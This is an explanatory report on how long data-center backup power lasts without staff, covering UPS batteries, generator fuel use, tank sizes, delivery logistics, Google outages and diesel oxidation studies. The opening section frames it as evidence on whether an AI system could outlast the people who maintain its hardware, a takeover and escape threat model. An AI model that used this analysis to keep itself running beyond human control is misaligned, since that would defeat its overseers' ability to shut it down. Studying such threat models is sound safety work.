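# How long data-center backup power lasts without maintenance: stored diesel, standby generators and UPS batteries

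## What happens when a data center loses grid power

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A power interruption of a fraction of a second can shut down thousands of servers, and restoring their services can take hours. Most data centers draw their power from the public grid, so operators install two layers of backup in case it fails. The first is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of power electronics with a battery that supplies power from the moment the grid fails. The second is the standby generators, diesel engines that each turn an alternator and sit idle except during tests and grid outages. They take over from the batteries within minutes and run for as long as their fuel, oil and parts last.

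Without maintenance, batteries lose capacity, diesel degrades and engines become less likely to start, each at a different rate. Those rates matter to the argument that an AI system could not outlast the people who maintain its hardware. As far as electricity goes, that argument is much stronger if unmaintained backup power lasts for days than if it lasts for years.

### One outage from start to finish

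Power normally enters the site through large transformers and passes through the UPS on its way to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of how large computing sites behave on the grid, the dominant type is the double-conversion UPS. It continuously converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and back, with the battery connected between the two stages. When the grid fails, the battery supplies the direct current instead, so power to the servers is not interrupted. Some operators save energy by running the UPS in "eco mode", in which grid power bypasses the conversion electronics. If the grid fails in this mode, the electronics need a few milliseconds to take over, during which the servers can normally run on energy stored in their own power supplies.

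How long the battery lasts depends on the design. A central UPS holds the load for minutes, about five at one Google site in the London region. Batteries mounted in the racks hold it for only tens of seconds. These units are small, typically 3–4 kilowatts each, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid. A less common design, the diesel rotary UPS, uses a spinning flywheel instead of a battery to supply power while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

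While the battery drains, a controller has to confirm that the voltage is gone and signal the engines to start. Once they are up to speed, it has to bring their alternating currents into step with one another and then close the breakers that connect them to the site's load. *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) allows several minutes for diesel generators to start. That is too long for a site whose rack batteries last tens of seconds, which needs another source, such as a faster engine or a larger battery, on line well before then. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes large site batteries that help the generators start and then share the longer-term supply with them, while the UPS covers the first milliseconds to minutes.

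The generators now feed the UPS, and the UPS feeds the servers. Pumps usually move diesel from the main bulk tank, which is often outdoors or underground, to a small "day tank" beside the engine. If the pumps fail, the engine can run out of fuel while the bulk tank is nearly full.

After grid power returns, the site stays on its generators at least until they have completed their minimum run time. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, this is typically about 20–30 minutes. The controls then move the load back to the grid, the engines cool down and stop, and the batteries recharge. Recharging generally takes hours because a UPS reserves only a small part of its capacity for it. If the grid failed again during that time, the batteries would be only partly charged.

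A site can go through the whole sequence without any blackout. A conventional UPS normally transfers the site to backup after a fairly shallow dip in voltage, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of power systems in AI data centers. Many sites also count dips and transfer only after a set number within a certain time. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives July 22, 2026 as the date when a single high-voltage line in Northern Virginia failed and protective equipment disconnected it as intended. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts left the grid, and the resulting voltage disturbance caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. Backup systems therefore operate more often than a count of blackouts would suggest, and each transfer to the generators uses at least about 20 minutes of fuel.

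### Three failures at Google

The sequence broke down on October 20, 2026 at the London-region site with the five-minute batteries, according to Google Cloud's timeline (2026). Two grid feeds, A and B, normally supply the site. A quarterly generator test six days earlier had revealed faults, and technicians had since opened the breaker on feed B to make repairs, which left the whole load on feed A. At 6:53 a.m. a cable fault outside the site cut feed A. The batteries took the load as designed, but the generators never started.

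The engines did not start because of where a voltage sensor was placed. The controller was set to start them only when neither feed had voltage, and it measured feed B on the grid side of the open breaker. That side still had voltage, so the controller sent no start signal, even though no power from feed B was getting past the breaker. A backup controller used the same logic and the same sensors. Staff tried to transfer the load by remote command, but the controller blocked that too.

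The batteries ran out at about 7:00. By then, staff were manually transferring the site to a third grid connection, which the operator keeps for maintenance and emergencies. It delivered power at 7:54, the data halls had electricity again at 8:20, and customers' services were largely back by 1:08 p.m. The amount of fuel in the tanks did not affect the outage or the recovery.

On March 29, 2025, Google's zone us-east5-c, a block of its cloud capacity in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power, and its UPS batteries then failed. Neowin's *Google's 'uninterruptible' power supply ironically interrupted Cloud with a six hour outage* (2025) quotes the incident report, which describes a "critical battery failure" in the UPS. Servers went down. Generator power was available, but generators normally supply the servers through the UPS, so engineers had to bypass the failed unit first. That took almost two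 hours. TechRadar's *A major Google Cloud outage was caused by uninterruptible power supplies being...interrupted* reports that engineers learned of the outage at 12:54 and restored power at 2:49. Services were disrupted for 6 hours and 10 minutes. The same could happen at an unmaintained site, where a worn-out battery can keep a working generator from powering the servers.

In an older case, from June 2020, two of Google's server clusters in its us-east1 region were running on generators during planned work at the utility's substation. After three hours, 17% of the engines began to run out of fuel. Google Cloud (2020) traced this to a failure in the system that delivers fuel to the engines, although the storage tanks held plenty. Operators on site found a workaround and began returning the engines to service about an hour after the first alert.

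People ended all three outages, though this is partly a selection effect, since companies publish reports on transfers that fail and seldom on those that work. The us-east1 site lost grid power again the next day after a lightning strike, and Google counts that event among the later tests of its repaired system.

### How often power is to blame

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, surveys their operators every year. Its *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) lists power as the most common cause of operators' most recent impactful outages in 2025, at 45%, down from 54% in 2024. Only 96 operators answered that question, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way and the fall may be noise. In answers to a separate question, the most common causes of power-related outages were UPS failures, followed by transfer switches (the devices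 that move the load from one source to another) and generators. Donnellan and colleagues do not expect grid loss to be a primary cause, because they assume a resilient site has its own supply. The 45% therefore mainly reflects problems with on-site equipment.

These figures are shares of outages. They do not give the chance that any one transfer will fail, because the survey data do not include successful transfers. They also describe sites with staff, who can cause failures as well as fix them. In the same research, 92% of respondents said that human error had contributed at least a little to their serious outages. In London, for example, the flaw in the controller did no harm until somebody opened a breaker. An empty site would avoid new mistakes of that kind, but nobody would be there to correct existing ones.

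Some sites also have less backup than the full chain. Donnellan and colleagues note that companies built some large AI training sites quickly, with relatively low resiliency, using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mining. They see a recent trend toward more resilient designs.

### What the staff do

Much of the routine work concerns fuel. The European Data Centre Association's *Data Centres Fuel Storage* (2020) recommends a full chemical check of every delivery and tests for microbes and oxidation every three months. Staff should drain water and dirt from the tanks at least monthly. The association advises installing a permanent polishing system, which pumps diesel from the bottom of the tank through a series of filters and back in at the top, fast enough to treat all the fuel in a week. Every few years, depending on the test results, staff should clean the tank and replace all the fuel.

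A polishing pump can run by itself for a while, but somebody has to change its filters. Most of the other work also needs people. Technicians run the generators under load to find faults before an outage, as happened in the quarterly test in London. They change engine oil, check the UPS batteries and replace the weak ones, and arrange for tanker trucks during a long outage. After the London failure, Google had the site's staff practice the manual emergency procedure twice per shift. They have about five minutes to finish it before the batteries run out.

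"Unattended" means that no person is on site or able to come, but automatic controls and remote commands still work. A remote operator, human or software, can therefore start an engine or open a motorized breaker, but no one can change a filter, free a stuck valve or connect a fuel truck. If the London site had been unattended that morning, with feed B's breaker already open, the remote command would still have failed. Recovery would then have depended on somebody correcting the controller's logic remotely while the controller still had power, or on the repair of the cable, which Google expected to take until November 13.

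### Storage life, run time and three cases

An estimate for an unattended site has to distinguish storage life, which is how long fuel or equipment stays usable while idle, from run time, which is how long the backup system supplies power once an outage begins. A tank of diesel may stay usable for a year but run the generators for only two days, and storing it more carefully does not extend the run time.

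Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, a study for the US Department of Defense, make a similar distinction for generators. They estimate both the chance that a generator is available when the outage starts and the average time it then runs before failing, which is 1,100 hours for a well-maintained diesel generator. They warn that poor maintenance can reduce reliability dramatically.

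The two lengths of time are not fully independent. Diesel that has formed sediment may still start an engine and then clog its filters some hours later, so that poor storage shows up as a short run time. For that reason the date of the outage matters as much as the size of the tank, and three dates cover the range:

- The outage begins on the day the staff leave. Fuel, engines and batteries are in the state that regular maintenance left them in, and run time is nearly the whole question.
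- The outage begins one year later. The grid has kept the batteries charged in the meantime, but nobody has tested the fuel or changed a part.
- The outage begins five years later, and storage life may decide the matter before a single engine turns.

In each case the grid then stays down for longer than the fuel can last.

In the one-year and five-year cases, brief grid disturbances also deplete the stored diesel before the long outage begins, because nobody replaces the fuel burned each time the site switches to its generators. At a minimum run time of 20–30 minutes, ten such events would use three to five hours' worth of fuel.

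## Counting the hours of fuel on site

At full load, a data center's tanks usually empty long before the diesel in them spoils, so an estimate of run time starts with quantity:

run time in hours = usable liters ÷ (load in kilowatts × liters burned per kilowatt-hour)

The load is everything the generators supply, including cooling. The usable liters are somewhat less than the tank's capacity, because tanks are not always full and pumps cannot draw the last of the fuel.

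### What a large generator burns

Large data centers typically use generators of two to four megawatts each, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. Virginia, the largest data-center market, had issued permits for more than 10,500 of them by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts, or about 2.6 megawatts each. Manufacturers publish their generators' fuel consumption at several loads. Caterpillar's *3516C Generator Set* (2016) gives 656.8 liters an hour for a 2.5-megawatt generator at full output, or 0.263 liters per kilowatt-hour. The table compares this generator with two others, from Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2015) and *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2023).

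| Load | Caterpillar, 2.5 MW (L/kWh) | Cummins, 2.4 MW (L/kWh) | Cummins, 3 MW (L/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.263 | 0.249 | 0.265 |
| Three-quarters | 0.272 | 0.264 | 0.268 |
| Half | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.275 |
| Quarter | 0.351 | 0.300 | 0.307 |

The 2023 sheet allows a tolerance of 10% either way, so that alone could put a 48-hour estimate off by about five hours. For a quick check, *Treibstoffversorgung bei Stromausfall* (Mayer, Degenhardt and colleagues), a German civil-protection guide to supplying fuel during blackouts, gives a rule of thumb of about 20 liters an hour for every 100 kilovolt-amperes of generator rating. At the usual power factor of 0.8, that is 0.25 liters per kilowatt-hour.

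### A 100-megawatt site at three loads

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and has 50 of the Caterpillar generators. Forty could carry the load at full output, but with all 50 running, each supplies 2 megawatts, or 80% of its rating. At that level they burn about 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour, or 27,000 liters an hour for the whole site. A 48-hour supply is about 1.3 million liters, or 26,000 liters per generator.

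If the operator shuts down most of the servers and the load falls to 10 megawatts, the formula gives 480 hours, or 20 days, from the same tanks. At 1 megawatt it gives 200 days. Cutting the load early matters because each hour at 100 megawatts uses as much fuel as ten hours at 10 megawatts. A site that waits a full day before reducing its load to 10 megawatts has 10 days left instead of 20.

Fuel use falls more slowly than load because an engine burns fuel just to keep itself turning, which this simple scaling ignores. Caterpillar's figures fit a straight line quite well, with each engine using about 73 liters an hour regardless of load, plus 0.23 liters for each kilowatt-hour delivered. If all 50 engines keep running at a very low load, nearly all the fuel goes to keeping them turning. The next table shows the effect. Its middle column extends the line below quarter load, the lowest on the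 data sheet, so the lower two figures in that column are rough.

| Site load | Simple formula | All 50 engines running | Only as many engines as needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |
| 10 MW | 20 days | 9 days | 20 days |
| 1 MW | 200 days | 14 days | about 175 days |

The controls therefore have to stop the engines the site no longer needs. In the last column, five engines at a time carry the 10-megawatt load, and one engine at 40% of its rating carries the 1-megawatt load.

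The other problem is that fuel often cannot move between engines. Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) describes one tank per generator as the company's standard arrangement. A site with separate tanks can still reach the times in the last column by running its engines in turn, each until its tank is empty. For that to work, nearly every engine must start when its turn comes, and the switchgear must be able to connect any of them to the servers still in use. If a generator can supply only its own data hall, a 1-megawatt load in that hall can draw on only one tank, and 26,000 liters will last three and a half days.

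Separate tanks can also shorten the site's runtime at full load. If ten of the 50 engines fail to start, the other 40 can carry the 100 megawatts at full output, but they empty their own tanks in about 39 hours, leaving about 260,000 liters unused under the ten that failed. With a shared bulk tank, the site would still run for 48 hours, but it would depend on the pumps and pipes that connect the tank to the engines.

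The longer estimates also depend on engine maintenance and the age of the fuel. An engine that runs for weeks needs fresh oil and filters, and at 1 megawatt the last of the diesel would sit in storage for half a year after the grid failed before it was burned.

### How much fuel sites keep

The lowest common standard is 12 hours, which the European Data Centre Association gives as the minimum for Tier certification, the Uptime Institute's rating of how well a site withstands failures. Individual sites usually keep more:

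- Microsoft stores enough for up to 48 hours.
- NTT's customer contracts require storage for 36 hours at each of four data centers in Hemel Hempstead, England, according to the Environment Agency's *Permit with introductory note* (2021).
- A data center in London's Docklands generally keeps 72 hours' worth, according to its own *Permit with introductory note* (2022).
- Latitude Media gives up to 96 hours as the general upper figure.

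Official rules for critical facilities fall in the same range. Article 708 of the US National Electrical Code requires 72 hours of on-site fuel for designated critical operations, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Protecting standby generators for mission critical facilities* explains. German authorities assume in their planning that operators of critical infrastructure can last 72 hours without a delivery.

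Full tanks can last much longer than the stated number of hours. The NTT permit lists the capacity of the tanks and the generators' maximum rate of fuel use, measured as heat. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, so full tanks at the four sites would last between 47 and 84 hours with every generator at its maximum, compared with the 36 hours in the contracts. However, the tanks may not be full when an outage begins. Keeping them full has also become more expensive. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reports that the conflicts in the Middle East have raised diesel prices by up to 40% in the United States and up to 80% elsewhere.

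Many sites combine the two tank arrangements. RPS's *Didcot North Data Centre Campus* (2025) describes a planned campus in Didcot, England, where each main generator has its own 19,300-liter tank and each generator compound has a top-up tank of about 40,000 liters. If the generators burn fuel at the same rate as Caterpillar's, the smaller tank lasts about 29 hours at full load. The top-up tank would run one generator for another 61 hours, or a dozen generators for about 5 more hours each.

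### Fuel burned in tests

Routine tests use some of the stored fuel, and at a staffed site a truck replaces it. *Permit QP3706LH*, another English permit, describes an operator that runs each engine at up to 10% load for up to half an hour in ten months of the year, and at full load for up to four hours twice a year, for a total of about 13 hours. On that schedule, a 2.5-megawatt engine like Caterpillar's would burn roughly 5,900 liters a year, nearly 90% of it in the two full-load runs. Microsoft's generators run for less than three hours a year, which would use at most about 2,000 liters each.

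If automatic controls kept up the whole English schedule at the 100-megawatt site after the staff left, each 26,000-liter tank would lose almost a quarter of its fuel in the first year and be empty before the end of the fifth. But full-load tests often need technicians to connect an artificial load, so the short monthly runs are more likely to continue. Those runs alone would use about 660 liters a year from each tank, leaving about 42 of its 48 hours of fuel after five years. Real transfers to generator power would use more, and some last for hours, according to Latitude Media. Some operators also run their generators to relieve the grid when demand is high.

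### What a delivery requires

Operators expect trucks to bring more fuel, so they do not size their tanks for an outage of weeks. Data Center Frontier's sponsored article *Fuel Resiliency Demands More Than Just a Fuel Supplier* describes a large site that burns over 7,000 gallons (26,500 liters) an hour, almost exactly the rate of the 100-megawatt example. A pump truck might unload 2,000 gallons an hour, so at least four must unload at once. Allowing for travel, reloading and limits on drivers' hours, the site might need 18 to 24 trucks in rotation, all passing through the one or two gates of a fenced generator yard. At 1 megawatt, one truck unloading for about an hour a day would be enough.

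In a wide blackout, getting fuel into trucks is harder than finding it. Germany holds reserves equal to 90 days of net oil imports, and Mayer and colleagues see no shortage of fuel. They say the problem is getting it from the depot to the user. Depots need electricity to load trucks, and very few of Germany's roughly 200 depots have emergency power for this. Depot generators are usually for firefighting. Gravity can partly drain a full tank, but only after checks on worker safety and pollution.

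The driver then has to get into the depot, where entry checks use an identity card, fingerprint or face scan. Another electronic check makes sure that each truck loads the right product. Computers record every liter for the customs office and the fuel's owner. Depots must keep these records even during a blackout, so the guide recommends a paper backup.

Refueling a generator takes a heating-oil truck or one built to supply construction sites. Trucks that supply filling stations often can't do it because they unload by gravity and have no pump or nozzle. Most large oil companies gave up their own fleets after the 1990s and hire outside carriers, so the guide advises local authorities to sign contracts with carriers before a crisis. It also advises them to decide in advance who gets fuel first. Its sample list includes the emergency services, hospitals, utilities and telecommunications networks,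 so a data center with a contract could still have to wait.

Even if all of this works, somebody has to connect the hose. At two of NTT's four sites, and for most generators at a third site, trucks fill the tank under each generator through a fill point in a lockable cabinet on its container. The largest of the four sites has 31 generators. An estimate for an unattended site should therefore count only the fuel already on site.

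### Hurricane Sandy at 75 Broad Street

The best-known case of a data center kept running by hand comes from October 2012, when Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan. The website-building company Squarespace kept servers in the hosting company Peer 1's data center at 75 Broad Street. According to Squarespace's notice to customers, reproduced by Green Data Center Blog (2012), the site had enough fuel for three to four days when it switched to generator power. Water began entering the lobby at 8:30 p.m., and by 10:30 the basement had flooded badly. At 5 a.m. Squarespace learned that the fuel pumps and tanks were under water. Three hours later, the generators were expected to run for at most four more hours.

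Only a small tank beside the generator, 17 floors up, remained. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Reliving Sandy*, the site drew only 400 kilowatts, so the tank held enough fuel for about six hours. Staff from Peer 1, Squarespace and another customer, Fog Creek Software, carried diesel up the stairs. According to *How do you get hundreds of gallons of fuel up 17 stories?*, they bought it from fuel trucks in the street and passed it from landing to landing, and several dozen people, including hired day laborers, may have taken part over several shifts. They continued for three days, until a temporary pump and fuel supply were in place. Squarespace's *The Data Center Diaries* reports no downtime from the power outage.

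At 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating 400 kilowatts takes about 2,900 liters of diesel a day, so people had to carry roughly 2.4 tonnes up 17 flights of stairs daily. A 100-megawatt site needs more than 200 times as much. Carrying the fuel upstairs worked because the site was small, there were trucks outside, and people were willing to climb.

Two other sites in the city shut down when flooding disabled their generators, and flooded streets then delayed the fuel they needed to recover, according to Availability Digest's *Hurricane Sandy*. Another company, Telx, ran on generators in New York for six days without downtime, its chief executive told a panel covered by NJTechWeekly's *NJ’s Data Centers Came Through Sandy Relatively Unscathed, NJTC Panelists Say*. None of the stores listed above would last six days at full load, so Telx very probably received deliveries. Staff also had trouble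 getting to work. Data Center Knowledge reported that fallen trees and gasoline shortages restricted the movement of people and supplies.

Ericson and Olis (2019), in *A Comparison of Fuel Choice for Backup Generators*, found no dataset on how often fuel deliveries fail, so they used a survey of hospitals after Hurricane Sandy. Of the 14 hospitals that lost grid power, two ran short of generator fuel. The sample is tiny, and a company that sells natural-gas generators, the main competitors to diesel ones, funded the study. Hospitals also tend to have larger fuel stores and higher delivery priority than commercial buildings. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, fuel meant for commercial generators went to the rescue effort instead.

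## Judging whether stored diesel has oxidized

Stored diesel spoils mainly by reacting with oxygen from the air and by collecting water, in which microbes grow. Water and microbes need separate checks. Oxidation continues even in a clean, dry tank, and estimates of how long diesel withstands it range from three months to more than three years. An unattended site could rely on its fuel a year after the staff leave only if the longer estimates are right.

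### From fresh fuel to a blocked filter

Oxidation is a chain reaction. Heat, light or a dissolved metal first strips a hydrogen atom from a fuel molecule, leaving a radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron. The radical combines with oxygen to form a peroxy radical, which takes a hydrogen atom from a neighboring molecule and becomes a peroxide. The neighbor is now a radical and repeats the process. *Re-Additization of Commercial Biodiesel Blends During Long-Term Storage*, a US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) study by Christensen, Alleman and McCormick, describes how some of the products then break down into alcohols, aldehydes and acids, while others join into larger molecules that no longer dissolve in the fuel.

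The acids corrode tanks and fuel systems. The insoluble material, a mixture of gums and fine particles, blocks filters and fouls the injectors that spray fuel into the cylinders. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions' *Diesel Fuel Long Term Storage and Treatment* (2009), a guide for the standby engines at a US nuclear site, warns that a faulty injector can wash the oil film off the cylinder walls and wear out the piston rings and liners.

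Molecules lose hydrogen most easily from carbon atoms that sit between two double bonds. Petroleum diesel has few of these carbon atoms, but they are common in FAME (fatty acid methyl esters, usually called biodiesel), which refiners and distributors blend into much road diesel. On the index that Christensen and colleagues use to count them, FAME from soybean oil typically scores 60 to 75, from canola oil 30 to 40, and from beef fat under 10.

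Producers add antioxidants to slow oxidation. An antioxidant gives a hydrogen atom to a peroxy radical and becomes a radical too stable to continue the chain reaction. The fuel therefore changes little while the antioxidant lasts. Once the antioxidant is nearly gone, peroxides can multiply quickly, acids follow, and solids tend to appear last. One blend in the NREL study lost a little over half of its measured resistance to oxidation in the equivalent of 12 months, then became too acidic to use after only eight more. Fuel can therefore pass its last inspection comfortably and still spoil before the next one would have been due.

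Warmth and metal parts in a generator installation both speed up the reaction. The usual rule is that diesel ages four times as fast at 43 °C as at 21 °C, or twice as fast for every 11 °C rise. Dissolved copper, iron and zinc start new reaction chains, so Savannah River Nuclear Solutions advises against copper pipes, brass regulators and galvanized fittings for fuel that contains FAME. Diesel containing FAME also dissolves copper from the pipes, and the copper then speeds the breakdown of the FAME, according to BSI's *Neue Erkenntnisse zur Lagerfähigkeit von Brennstoffen für Netzersatzanlagen* (2015), the German federal information-security office's summary of a field study of generator fuel.

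### What the tests can predict

The most informative laboratory test is also the slowest. It is D4625, the *Standard Test Method for Middle Distillate Fuel Storage Stability at 43 °C* (2021), published by the American standards body ASTM. A technician filters the fuel, puts 400 milliliters in each of several vented glass bottles and leaves them in a dark oven for 4 to 24 weeks. The technician then filters the fuel again and adds the weight of the solids to the weight of the gum left on the glass. One week in the oven is equivalent to about one month of storage at 21 °C.

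D4625 predicts storage stability better than faster tests do, but ASTM designed it to measure how fuel reacts with air in the absence of water, reactive metals and dirt, and a generator's tank may contain all three. The rule that one week of testing represents one month of storage predates ultra-low-sulfur diesel and biodiesel, and Christensen and colleagues point out that nobody had verified it with modern fuels. All the "simulated" months and years below depend on this rule.

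A quicker method, D2274, is useful mainly for comparing fuels. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Oxidation Stability of Distillate Fuel Oil (Accelerated Method)* (2019) cautions that the result may not predict how much solid material will form in a real tank over a given period.

For fuel that contains FAME, laboratories generally use the Rancimat test. They heat a sample to 110 °C, blow air through it and pass the air into pure water. When the antioxidant runs out, the fuel gives off volatile acids that sharply increase the water's conductivity. The time until this increase is called the induction period. The US standard for diesel with 6–20% FAME requires at least 6 hours, and the European road-diesel standard, EN 590, requires at least 20.

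A long induction period is a good sign, but it cannot be converted into a storage life. Two of the blends that Christensen and colleagues aged started at 7.9 and 17.9 hours, and both lasted a simulated 32 months. The test is more useful as a pass-fail check. In their own data and the earlier results they collected, every blend that started above 6 hours lasted more than six simulated months, and all but one lasted more than a year.

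The acid number is the number of milligrams of potassium hydroxide needed to neutralize the acid in one gram of fuel. The US limit for blends with 6–20% FAME is 0.3. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions calls it a leading indicator because acids increase before particles form. But it lags behind the induction period. In seven of the eight NREL blends that lost almost all their resistance to oxidation, the acid number had already passed the limit by the time the induction period fell below half an hour. Staff who track only acidity may find out too late to save the fuel by adding more antioxidant.

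The last measurement, the weight of solid particles in a liter of fuel, bears most directly on whether an engine will run. The Savannah River guide sets a limit of 5 milligrams per liter for new fuel and 20 for stored fuel, and describes the higher limit as the most that will not interfere with the engine. It recommends testing every three months and planning a remedy at 10 milligrams per liter, because above roughly 8 to 10, how fast oxidation will accelerate becomes extremely hard to predict.

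Laboratory aging studies are not precise enough to show whether a fuel would stay under that limit. Christensen and colleagues report that several well-preserved blends had less than 4 milligrams of solids per 100 milliliters. That threshold equals 40 milligrams per liter, twice the nuclear-site limit. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test methods, but a fuel with "no measurable solids" in an aging study may still leave solids on a filter.

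### Three months or three years

Savannah River Nuclear Solutions gives the shortest storage lives. Its guide gives as little as three to six months for cracked fuels, which refineries make by breaking up larger molecules, and about four months for ultra-low-sulfur diesel and a 5% FAME blend without stabilizing additives. It describes even treated fuel as highly susceptible to oxidation after a year. The guide compiles good practice and reports no aging tests to support these numbers. Some of its chemistry is also doubtful, such as its description of ultra-low-sulfur diesel as very polar. The hydrocarbons that make up nearly all of that fuel are barely polar.

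Industry figures are a little longer and no better documented. Steve Fairfax, a reliability consultant, said in a talk reported by Data Center Knowledge that ultra-low-sulfur diesel lasts six months at most. Mission Critical Magazine's *Solving Fuel Problems at Mission Critical Facilities*, which promotes a fuel supplier's testing service, gives 12 months. *Langzeitbetrieb von Energieerzeugungsanlagen* (2024), which MG Power Engineering wrote for Switzerland's energy office, lists about one year for EN 590 diesel and three years for low-sulfur heating oil, a similar fuel.

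These round numbers may come more from planning assumptions than from measurement. EN 590 is written on the assumption that a buyer will burn the fuel within 90 days. The US limits on FAME blends are meant to keep the fuel stable for up to six months of normal storage. Fuel that meets such a standard may last much longer, but the standard does not guarantee this.

*Storage Stability of 50% Biodiesel Blends and Neat Biodiesel* (Fioroni, Cavaleri and colleagues, 2025) reports NREL tests of two petroleum diesels kept in the D4625 oven for 12 weeks, equivalent to about a year of clean, dry storage. Neither developed peroxides or acids, and any solids were probably too few to detect. In a separate rapid oxidation test, one fuel's resistance fell from 120 minutes to 109 and the other's from 100 to 94, so both kept more than 90%. These results are good evidence against a general limit of three to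 six months. But they cover only two fuels, both fairly stable to begin with, and the experiment ended long before either spoiled, so they give a minimum life but no maximum.

Earlier NREL experiments ran for longer. In *Long-Term Storage Stability of Biodiesel and Biodiesel Blends* (2014), Christensen and McCormick mixed FAME into diesel from hydrocracked and hydrotreated feedstocks. According to the Savannah River guide, hydrocracking and hydrotreating cause poor stability. Every blend with 5% FAME remained stable for a simulated three years, but some with 20% did not. The blends that failed were made from FAME that had many weak points and barely met the minimum induction period. The base diesel also affected stability considerably.

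The later study by Christensen and colleagues used fuel as customers would receive it. They collected blends with roughly 20% FAME from 12 US states, made one more themselves, and counted each as spoiled when its acid number reached 0.3. The results varied enormously:

- One blend, from Nashville, lasted about 4 simulated months. Its induction period was 2.3 hours on arrival, well below the 6-hour minimum.
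- Of the 12 blends that met the minimum, the weakest lasted 16 months and the next 20.
- Five lasted between 32 and 42 months.
- The other five still met the 6-hour minimum after a simulated three years. One of them had hardly changed, going from 21.9 hours to 21.0.

Biodiesel's trade association helped fund both this study and the 2025 one. The supplier who warns of short lives also has a commercial interest, because it sells testing. The data don't read like advertising, since they include a blend that failed in four months. That result also makes the Savannah River figure look less extreme. Four months is a reasonable minimum for fuel that nobody tested on delivery, but a poor estimate of how long typical fuel lasts.

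Christensen and colleagues also found that a fresh dose of antioxidant could extend the life of an aging blend to three years or more. It worked best while the induction period was still between 2 and 4 hours, and the one attempt made when the period was below half an hour failed. Someone has to sample the fuel, measure its induction period and add the right dose, so this normally wouldn't be possible at an unattended site.

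### What German generators had in their tanks

The results from real installations are much worse. Between spring and autumn 2014, researchers from the Institut für Wärme und Oeltechnik (IWO), an institute for oil heating, sampled the fuel of 74 of Germany's estimated 9,000 or more emergency generators. The interior ministry had initiated the study. BSI's summary sorts the samples into four groups:

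| Condition of the fuel | Diesel | Diesel and heating oil mixed | Heating oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| No longer usable | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Burn at once or replace within three months | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Usable, but test again within six months | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| No restrictions | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| Total | 25 | 18 | 31 |

About a third of the diesel samples were unusable, compared with one in 16 of the heating-oil samples. Because there were so few samples, the true shares may be anywhere from 17–52% for diesel and 2–21% for heating oil, but the gap is too wide to plausibly be due to chance. BSI says early results from about 100 further samples showed the same tendencies.

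BSI concludes that 60% of the diesel generators would very probably have stopped soon after starting or not started at all. That figure includes the seven samples in the second group as well as the eight unusable ones. But the advice for those seven was to burn the fuel immediately or replace it within three months, which makes sense only if an engine could still burn it. The study also did not test how engines ran on the fuel, although BSI knows of one case in which aged diesel wrecked a generator's engine. The figure of 32%, which counts only the unusable samples, is easier to defend.

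A diesel with an induction period below 20 hours, the minimum in the European standard EN 590, is less stable than the standard requires but has not necessarily spoiled. BSI reports that 18 of the 25 diesel samples fell below that minimum. Eight of the 13 American blends were below it before they went into the oven, yet five of those eight lasted more than two and a half simulated years.

The contamination results are more worrying. Four of the 25 diesel tanks contained between 40 and 344 milligrams of solids per kilogram of fuel, above the European limit of 24. At diesel's usual density, that limit is about 20 milligrams per liter, practically the same as the nuclear-site limit for stored fuel.

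### Why the bottles did better than the tanks

Age explains part of this, but it is impossible to say how much. Fuel in German emergency generators sometimes sits for several years, and BSI gives no ages for the samples. Staff also top up tanks after test runs, so a tank often holds a mix of old and new fuel. The German study therefore shows how often tanks were in bad condition in 2014, but not how many months diesel takes to reach that condition.

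Heat is another difference. All 74 samples came from day tanks, and heaters sometimes keep the engine beside the tank at 30–40 °C so that it starts quickly. If the fuel reached the same temperature, it would age roughly two to three times as fast as at 21 °C, by the doubling rule. Modern engines also pump more fuel than they burn and return the warm surplus to the day tank. Months in a warm tank matter more than this brief heating, which may do little harm in itself. *Diesel Fuel Oxidation Stability* (Hartikka, Kiiski and colleagues, 2013) found no sign of deterioration in several diesels run through a high-pressure injection system.

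The cooler bulk tanks protected diesel better, but BSI mentions spot checks in which fuel from some main tanks had also aged to the limit of usability. A site with one large tank under each generator probably falls between the warmer and cooler tanks, because the fuel sits near the engine but there is far more of it to warm.

The laboratory bottles also contained no copper and hardly any water, while many of the installations had copper fuel lines and five of the 25 German diesel samples exceeded the limit of 200 milligrams of water per kilogram. FAME adds to the water problem because it can dissolve up to 1,500 milligrams of water per kilogram, according to MG Power Engineering.

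BSI mainly blames FAME, which has made up as much as 7% of German diesel since 2007. It states that FAME breaks down into water and acids over time even under ideal storage conditions, and that this alone can make the diesel unfit for an engine fairly quickly. The NREL experiments contradict the second claim, because blends with 5% FAME stayed stable for three simulated years in near-ideal conditions. But heat and copper can't be the whole explanation either, because 22 of the 31 heating-oil samples were in perfect condition despite coming from the same kind of warm day tank. A combination of these causes fits both sets of results best, with a few percent of FAME doing little harm in clean glass but much more in a warm, damp tank with copper pipes.

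Evidence from vehicles is consistent with this interpretation. Concawe, a research body of the European oil industry, published a study of diesel containing 10% FAME stored in vehicle tanks. How fast the fuel aged depended strongly on storage conditions and varied widely between vehicle designs.

The fuels in the German comparison were not assigned at random, so operators who chose heating oil may also have looked after their tanks better. The institute behind the study has since become part of en2x, a fuel-industry association, and recommending heating oil does not conflict with that industry's interests. Neither point seems likely to explain a fivefold difference.

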